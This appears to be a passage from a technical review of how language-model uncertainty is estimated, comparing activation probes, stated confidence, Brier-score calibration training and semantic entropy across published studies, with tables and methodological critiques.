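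Probe results also depend on how answers are labelled right or wrong. A person checked the automatic labels for 100 answers from each of three datasets. On SciQ, the person agreed with 55% of the labels from a common word-overlap formula and 94% of those from a language model. Probes trained on the language model's labels also had the highest AUROC. Part of that advantage may come from testing them against labels from the same language model, but the human check suggests that most of the problem lies with the word-overlap labels.

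### More than the text of the question?

The activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so the important question is whether the weights add information that an outsider could not work out from the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, which suggests that the weights add such information. But simple word counts came fairly close to matching some of their probes.

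For questions about people, fame is another strong clue. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two open models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Most of the wrong answers depended little on whom the question was about, which made them close to guesses. A probe on LLaMA-3-8B separated these guesses from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page gave an AUROC of 0.87 without any access to the model, so it is reasonable to suspect that the probe mostly detects how obscure the person is.

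A probe that reads a finished answer should also predict correctness better than signals computed from the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that a high probe score doesn't show this, and that the probe should be compared with a baseline that combines several output signals. Even a single output signal can do nearly as well as a probe, or better. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared four kinds of probe with scores computed from the outputs of three models. On TriviaQA, the best probe for each model had AUROCs of 0.783, 0.812 and 0.818, compared with 0.774, 0.774 and 0.806 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the best probe beat the best output score by about 0.14 and 0.15 for two models. For the third, Gemma3-12B, an output score with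 an AUROC of 0.790 beat every probe.

Small gains like those on TriviaQA are fragile. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which applies probes to financial questions, reports that mislabelled answers or overlap between training and test data can change such comparisons.

### Changing the dataset and the format

A deployed probe will receive questions unlike its training data. Srey and colleagues simulated this by training probes on one dataset and testing them on another, with either the same answer format or a different one. The table gives AUROCs for linear probes. The first column averages over all five models, and the other two columns are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

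| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Activation at last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

The lookback ratio is the share of attention that goes to the question rather than to the answer so far, measured separately for each attention head. A probe trained on these ratios transferred almost perfectly from one short-answer dataset to another, but fell nearly to chance when the format changed. Probes trained on plain activations also lost most of their advantage. A probe with thousands of inputs can learn patterns that accompany errors in one format but are unrelated to them in another. Non-linear probes, which can fit more of these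 patterns, generally transferred worse.

Internal variance reduces the activations and output to three numbers. To get the first, each layer's activation is scaled to length 1, the results are averaged, and the length of that average is subtracted from 1. This number is larger when the activations point in different directions. The second is how widely the activations vary across layers, and the third is the entropy of the output. A probe on these numbers has only three weights to learn, so it has little capacity to memorise a dataset's peculiarities.

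There is still reason to be careful with its score of 0.746. A probe with a single number as input learns only a threshold and which side of it means "right". That side can differ between datasets, which is why entropy scored below 0.5. Srey and colleagues found the same instability in the two layer measures that make up the rest of internal variance. Some of these single-number probes even did better on new datasets than on the ones they were trained on, which the researchers attribute to unreliable fitting. On Gemma-3-12B, the ranking of the methods changed considerably, and no input was consistently best.

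### From short answers to whole paragraphs

Srey and colleagues then tried a larger change by having three models write texts of up to 512 tokens about 500 subjects: people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. One language model split the texts into single factual claims, and another judged each claim true or false. The probes had trained only on the roughly 7,000 short benchmark answers. For comparison, the researchers trained other probes on 256 labelled claims from one set of biographies. The table gives average AUROCs on the eight sets of texts that none of the probes had trained on.

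| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last activation, trained on biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Last activation, trained on benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Best probe trained on benchmarks | 0.687 | 0.615 | 0.664 |
| Entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

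Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers vary in meaning. Srey and colleagues conclude that benchmark-trained probes are a low-compute starting point when nobody has labelled the new kind of text, because they need only one answer instead of the five that semantic entropy needs. But plain entropy also needs only one answer, and it requires no training. In every column, it is within one standard error of the best probe. Internal variance, which includes entropy as one of its three numbers, does no better than entropy alone. On these texts, the activations seem to have added almost nothing to what the output already showed.

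The scores are also noisy. For most subjects, the judge had no reference text to check claims against. In some sets, the judge accepted nearly all the claims. For example, it accepted 95% of Gemma's 637 claims about books, which leaves about 30 errors to detect.

In a further experiment, a different model read the finished text, and the probe used that model's activations. With internal variance, the probe scored 0.681 on Qwen-3-8B's texts using Qwen-3-8B's own activations, and 0.687 using those of a Qwen model half the size. On Gemma's texts, the smaller Qwen model's activations worked better than Gemma's own (0.629 against 0.591), although using Gemma's activations on Qwen's texts lowered the score. The method is useful for checking commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. But the results weaken the idea that the probe reads something like self-knowledge, because another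 model's activations on the same text can predict correctness about as well.

### A false answer that feels familiar

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near Chicago's because he taught law and began his political career there. Cheang and colleagues use this example to argue that probes detect whether a model is recalling something, which is different from whether the answer is true. (Their true counterpart, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself mistaken. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

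They build on an earlier account of how models recall facts. In the early layers, the activations at "Obama" fill with information about him. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last position, and the upper layers use it to produce the name of a city. The same steps would correctly complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of". With "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", the model has little information about the person to carry forward, so if it answers "Portland", it is guessing mostly from the form of the sentence.

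A detector of familiarity would flag "Portland" and accept "Chicago" in both Obama sentences. Obama's fame is the same in both, and entropy is little help if his association with Chicago is strong enough to concentrate the probability there. Sampling again could keep producing "Chicago", which would make this a self-consistent error. To catch it, a probe would need to detect whether the model connects Chicago to Obama specifically as his birthplace. The activations could carry that signal if the model has also learned about Honolulu but associates Obama more strongly with Chicago. If it never learned his birthplace, the signal may not be there.

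Cheang and colleagues tested the argument on their 12,293 Wikidata questions. To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated, as when the model answered Chicago for Obama. Otherwise they called it unassociated, as when it answered Portland for Johnston. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well each method separated each type of error from right answers.

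| Method, on LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

At one threshold, a detector caught 60% of the associated errors but also flagged 32% of the correct answers. Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that led to associated errors.

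These errors make up only 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, but they are more common for the people users are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of all answers about the least-viewed people and 14% of answers about the most-viewed. A test set full of obscure names can therefore make a probe look better than it would be in use.

The results show that familiarity explains much, but not necessarily all, of what probes detect. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor for practical use, but it is well above chance on errors that fame and the answer's probability don't help detect. Cheang and colleagues also took the last-token activation only from the final layer, while Azaria and Mitchell, and Zhou and colleagues, found that middle layers often work better. The errors that Cheang and colleagues selected depend on the person's name as much as right answers do, so these errors resemble right answers in at least one respect.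 Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that other interventions, not used in the sorting, gave the same pattern.

The fifty-example direction of Armstrong and colleagues is some evidence against a pure familiarity account, because it could pick out the right option even though the question's subject was equally familiar for every option. The recall account could still explain this result if the right option is usually also the one most strongly associated with the question. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test a probe on the best layer with many questions like the one about Obama's birthplace, where the strongest association is wrong.

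### Wrong answers supplied by the prompt

A misleading association can also come from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets that include a supporting passage for each question. They had a language model rewrite the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the true passage and 15 with the false one. The models answered most questions correctly nearly every time when given the true passage, but answered many incorrectly nearly every time when given the false one.

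The researchers examined questions that a model usually got right by itself but usually got wrong after reading a false passage. On these questions, all three models became more confident after reading the passage, even though it conflicted with what they had learned. Their measured uncertainty became concentrated at lower values, most strongly in Gemma3-12B.

The measure has a weakness. Zhou and colleagues compute it from the K highest raw scores a₁, …, a_K for the next token, before softmax:

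uncertainty = K / Σ (aₖ + 1).

Adding the same amount to every raw score lowers this number without changing any probability. The paper's opening example is still valid. When asked who was president of the United States, Qwen2.5-7B began its answer with "Joe". When told falsely that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it began with the first token of "Oliver". Among the five tokens the paper lists for each case, the top one has a probability of about 98% without the false statement and over 99.9% with it.

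People often give a model a passage because they want it to rely on that passage, so a model that confidently repeats a false claim from it may be working as intended. An uncertainty estimate that measures fidelity to the passage will show low uncertainty in that case, however wrong the answer. Zhou and colleagues present their probe results as a test of answers without added passages, so whether a probe would catch these errors remains open. For a system that looks up documents before answering, testing the probe on answers with added passages is more important.

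### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. The clearest experiments concern familiarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for directions that were active on one group and not the other across all four types of entity. One direction was active on names like LeBron James, and another on invented names like "Wilson Brown".

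They then added these directions to the activations of the chat version of the model while it answered, using random directions of the same strength as a control. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions, and made it decline to answer about a famous player. Removing the model's ability to write in that direction sharply reduced its refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the entity's name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so the experiment is better evidence of what a strong intervention can do than of the signal's normal role.

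*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tends to refuse by default, and features for known entities suppress that tendency. The paper suggests that a model often makes things up when it recognises a name, which switches off the refusal, but lacks the fact in question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) fits this explanation. In a family of Polish models, recognition of an entity appeared long before reliable facts about it. A forum post, *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that in Arabic the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that the familiarity features still work as usual on this false belief.

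These experiments support only the claim that the models use a signal of whether they recognise the subject. That signal does not indicate whether a particular answer about the subject is true. Ferrando and colleagues found another direction in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 and was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. But they found it by comparing right and wrong answers with all refusals excluded, so it was active on questions the model answered wrongly. *Abstention Geometry*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, similarly reports that the model's activations clearly represent whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is distinct from the model's tendency to abstain.

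## The confidence a model states in words, and how it differs from what a probe reads

People who use a model through a website usually can't read its activations, but they can ask it how sure it is. Its answer, in words or as a number, is its stated confidence. Getting it takes a few extra tokens and no labelled data, but it is often less informative than a probe on the same model, and researchers have begun to work out why.

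### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a percentage, but it can also choose from a list of phrases. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give the model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and tell it which tenth of the probability scale each one covers. Kadavath and colleagues used a method that doesn't require the model to choose a number. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the confidence. Two answers that the model would both label "True" can still get different scores, such as 0.6 and 0.95. This method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

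The format of the stated confidence seems to matter only moderately. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on thousands of trivia questions. The ten phrases gave an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12. A number from 0 to 100 gave 0.73 and 0.16, and a single digit gave 0.68 and 0.17. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which doesn't require asking the model about its confidence, had an AUROC of 0.75.

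Smaller models may state almost the same confidence every time. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance.

Researchers can ask before the model answers or after. As with probes, only a rating given afterwards can reflect the answer itself.

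### Formed after the answer, stored and retrieved

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate automatically and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these possibilities. Their prompt contained a question, Gemma's own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the activation at the line break cannot depend on the request. If changing that activation changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant before the request.

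They first extracted a direction that separates high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. They then steered the model by adding this direction to its activations as it ran, at one token and one layer at a time. At the line break, steering raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering also worked at the colon just before the rating, where the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the token from which the model had begun its answer.

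Steering shows that an activation can influence the rating, but a strong push might do so artificially. The patching experiment restores the model's own activations instead. The researchers took answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was. The stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. Restoring it at the line break brought back part of the confidence, most at layer 25. Restoring it at the colon brought back nearly all of the confidence, but only after layer 30, and restoring it at the token after the line break brought back almost none.

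An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives good evidence that the line-break activation carries confidence itself, not just the answer from which the model could later work out a rating. They moved the activation from one question to another, and the rating changed even though the second question and its answer stayed the same. An activation from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence case, and one from a high-confidence case raised the rating of a low-confidence case. Swaps between two cases with similar confidence had much less effect.

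They blocked attention between tokens to trace how information about the answer reaches the confidence rating. With a short prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of cases. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer, at earlier layers, changed it in about 20%. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

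This is probably not the only route. When the link to the line break was blocked, about four in five ratings still began with the same token. In the longer prompt with ten phrases, blocking that link had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or more tokens in between also relay the information. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, replacing the line-break activation with an average had little effect, which the researchers attribute to further copies of the information in the reasoning text. They call retrieval "the dominant rather than the sole" pathway. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and on maths and general-knowledge questions.

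The stored estimate reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activation explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But on these trivia questions, the token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did.

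### A direction for accuracy and a direction for confidence

If a model stores an estimate of its confidence and reports it, the report could still be wrong because the estimate is poor. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that better information is elsewhere in the activations and that the model makes little use of it when stating its confidence.

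Researchers tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one prompt, they asked the model only to solve a problem. In another, they asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. Each model attempted each question 50 times, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the solving prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output at layer 21 correlated with that share at r = 0.80. A similar probe on the rating prompt predicted the number the model would state even more accurately.

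The weights of the two probes point in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries, the size of this model's activations, would usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

Two probes can have nearly orthogonal weights and still give correlated predictions, because the activations vary in correlated ways. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten directions for stated confidence and ten for accuracy. After they removed the stated-confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. The most similar combinations of the two sets had a correlation of at most 0.40, and usually between 0.23 and 0.36. In these models, stated confidence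 is therefore largely, but not entirely, separate from the accuracy signal.

Researchers compared a prompt that asked a model only to rate its confidence with a joint prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. Under each prompt, they subtracted the average activation for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two resulting directions was as high as +0.26 under the rating prompt but reached −0.63 under the joint prompt, where the direction for higher stated confidence was partly opposed to the direction for higher accuracy.

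Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of competence. Their set-up makes that explanation doubtful, because the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal may come from the model expecting to solve the problem, or just from the different wording of the prompt. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if the model solved the problem first and then rated its answer, which is the order Kumaran and colleagues used.

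To repair the stated number, the researchers built a steering direction for confidence. They used eleven versions of the rating prompt, most with a note telling the model to be more cautious or more confident, and averaged the differences between high and low ratings of the same question. Adding this direction changed ratings fairly smoothly. On the MATH problems, positive steering raised Llama's average rating from 45% to 86%, and negative steering lowered it to 18%. To set the stated number, they use the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving the question, then choose the steering strength that, on average, produces that estimate.

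| Calibration error on MATH | Stated | Stated, after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement ranges from about 3-fold to more than 10-fold. But the steered number is the probe's estimate stated in the model's words, averaged over 50 ratings. An operator who can steer a model can also read its activations and report the probe's estimate directly. Miao and Ungar did not compare their method with this direct approach or with a simple recalibration of the original ratings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required information from the activations.

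### How much of the gap is missing recalibration

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) separates ranking from calibration more cleanly. It studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained further to predict news events. A typical question is which court will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terrorism charge. Usually, the model receives several news articles, then reasons before giving an answer with a probability.

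The researchers trained probes on activations from the prompt and the reasoning, then compared the best probe with the model's stated probability on 3,020 answers to 302 questions. They repeated this with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on a similar set of questions.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
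| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecaster, the probe and the stated probability ranked answers equally well. But the stated probability was too high at the upper end. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. Recalibration would correct much of this overconfidence.

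Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe recovers a calibrated signal that the model distorts when stating its confidence. But a difference in fitting would explain the forecaster's result more simply. The probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, whereas the researchers did not use labelled answers to adjust the stated probabilities before the comparison. The prompt did tell the model that the Brier score would decide its reward, and the model's training may also have shaped its numbers. The researchers also appear to have picked the forecaster's probe from a grid of 756 by its results on the same test questions, which would inflate its measured performance.

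Some of the reported gap between stated confidence and probe scores therefore exists because the stated confidence was not recalibrated. A fair comparison would fit both scores to the same labelled answers. Sarfati and colleagues came close to this in a separate test on competition maths, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. After recalibration, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still clearly better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best other score, which came from token probabilities.

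Recalibration cannot explain the ranking gap in the two GLM models, but part of the gap arose because the reasoning that the probes read sometimes already contained a draft answer or a stated probability. Without those cases, the probe's AUROC on GLM-4.7-Flash was 0.055 higher than that of stated confidence, with a 95% interval that included zero (−0.006 to 0.111). On GLM-4.5-Air it was 0.110 higher (0.069 to 0.149), so at least one model's activations contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not convey. The forecaster may lack such a gap because of its specialised training, though its stated confidence also ranked answers poorly (AUROC 0.587) on questions from a different news source.

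Reasoning seems to contribute little to the stated confidence. The researchers made a larger forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning. On the main test questions, its average confidence per question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after reasoning.

### When the ranking differs too

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports a much larger difference between activations and output. The researchers gave five small models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes planted a wrong result in an earlier step, such as 3 + 3 in place of 3 × 3. A linear probe distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, while the best score computed from the output probabilities reached 0.694. When asked to rate their confidence, the models used almost only the two ends of the scale, and their answers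 were wrong about equally often at both.

No relabelling could close this gap in ranking, but the probe ranks prompts by whether they contain a planted error. When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. The probe and the stated confidence therefore both failed to predict mistakes. A probe trained on right and wrong answers might have done better, but Goel and colleagues did not test one. The prediction test is also weak, because the models that answered without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so there were few cases where the planted error could have changed the outcome.

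The near-perfect detection also comes partly from the text itself. The vectors that enter the first layer, averaged over all tokens, gave an AUROC of about 0.91 before the model had done any processing. The probe had learned more than a list of suspicious numbers, since it recognised types of planted error that were missing from its training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.916. Still, because detection works so well on unprocessed word vectors, it is weak evidence that the model itself detects the error.

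Cacioli's comparison is more direct, because the probe and the stated confidence had to predict the same thing. On Gemma 3 4B's answers to the 1,000 trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.805 for a probe on the last layer, 0.837 for one on a middle layer, and 0.554 for the stated percentage. Relabelling the percentages can't help much, because 97.7% of them are nearly identical. For this small model, the activations contain a lot of information about correctness that is missing from its stated confidence.

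A probe can recover information that a network merely passes along, so its success does not show that the model has hidden knowledge it could report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Early in the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). But a probe also found the right sentence 37.2% of the time in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The probe had also been trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model was given none.

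### Training models to state better confidence

If a model's activations contain information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence does not convey, training might teach the model to state it. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not penalize guessing, and it does not depend on the stated confidence.

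Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from that reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²,

where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. With p = 0.7, stating 70% yields 0.49 on average and stating 100% yields 0.40. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

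The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, penalties that are lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Some of these rules can reward deliberately wrong answers. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and this penalty is subtracted, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns an average of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.19 when p is 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule, suitably weighted against the reward for correctness, avoids this problem.

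*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) reports a related failure in training forecasters. Rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration, and rewarding only the Brier score made the model explore less on hard questions. This may be because a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns an average Brier reward of −p(1 − p). That reward is highest when the answer is certain to be right or wrong, so raising the chance of success from 0 to 30% lowers it.

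Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the supporting paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared this model with one trained only for correctness, and with several ways of estimating that second model's confidence.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
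|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness: stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Trained for correctness: linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Trained for correctness: separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Trained for correctness: answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Trained with the Brier term: stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%, and made the stated confidence much more useful, including on unfamiliar datasets. The stated confidence also ranked answers better than the linear probe did. That probe used only the final layer, where other studies often find a weaker signal than in the middle layers, so this result does not show that trained confidence statements beat a well-chosen probe. The calibration error on unfamiliar data was still large, at 0.21.

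*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses an algebraically identical reward and examines what training changes inside the model. The changes were concentrated in the late layers, where the model converts activations into a stated number. This fits the idea that the model already had a usable signal and that training improved how that signal reaches the output.

The gains in ranking do not always appear. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but the AUROC did not rise. Before this training, fewer than 5% of the model's answers came with a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model only on the basis of outputs it actually produces, and the researchers show that the push towards any confidence value i is

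πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that value, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it and J is the model's current average reward. If the model says "30%" once in a thousand answers, the push towards "30%" is a thousandth of what the difference in reward would otherwise give. The model therefore learned to shift between a few high values, which is enough to correct its average confidence but not to pick out its mistakes. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

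To fix this, Wang and colleagues train the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 30 times out of 50, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then choose equal numbers of answers for every target value, so that the training covers the whole scale. The model learns to state confidence from all the answers, but to reason only from the right ones. They report better calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

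Cacioli's preregistered experiment showed the need for low-confidence training examples. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set its confidence target, between 5% and 95%. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only questions where its most common answer was right. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target at or near 95%. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and under the registered rules the project had to stop.

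Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, labelling this as exploratory. On new questions the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. But it now stated only 5% or 95% confidence. Answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 percentage points. False answers in the training data can't fully explain this drop, because the filtered version had none and lost just as much. The result needs replication, and even the improved statements ranked answers less well than a probe on the original model.

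Other researchers avoid the stated number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces it with a readout that training can adjust directly, without the model first having to write a particular number. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when its right answers to a question agree in meaning and its wrong answers differ. The confidence then comes from how much several answers agree.

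## Disagreement between samples and between models

An operator can also estimate confidence from disagreement, either among several answers from one model or among answers from different models. A model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case only comparing it with another model could reveal the error.

### Sampling one model

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy, a widely used measure of disagreement between samples. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy over the groups.

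To form the groups, they use a smaller language model that judges whether one statement implies another. Two answers share a group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. The researchers checked 300 answers by hand and found that these judgements were right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers s that express it,

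p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all s in c,

and semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), over all meanings c.

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the strings is still 1.36 bits. But the two Paris answers form one group with a probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits.

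A finite sample contains only some of the possible meanings, so the sum has to be estimated. The paper's printed estimator averages −log p(c | x) over the groups, with equal weight for each group. In the Paris example, that would give 1.74 bits instead of 0.47, because the unlikely "London" counts as much as the likely "Paris". Scores from different implementations may therefore not be comparable.

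Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT-30B, a model from Meta, with ten sampled answers per question. On TriviaQA, the model's answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when it got the question right and 3.89 when it got it wrong. Semantic entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on TriviaQA the count alone worked almost as well. Semantic entropy worked best with moderate randomness in the sampling, because too little made the samples nearly identical and too much made the answers worse. The correctness labels came from a word-overlap formula, a type of label that Srey and colleagues later found unreliable, so the exact AUROCs may be inaccurate.

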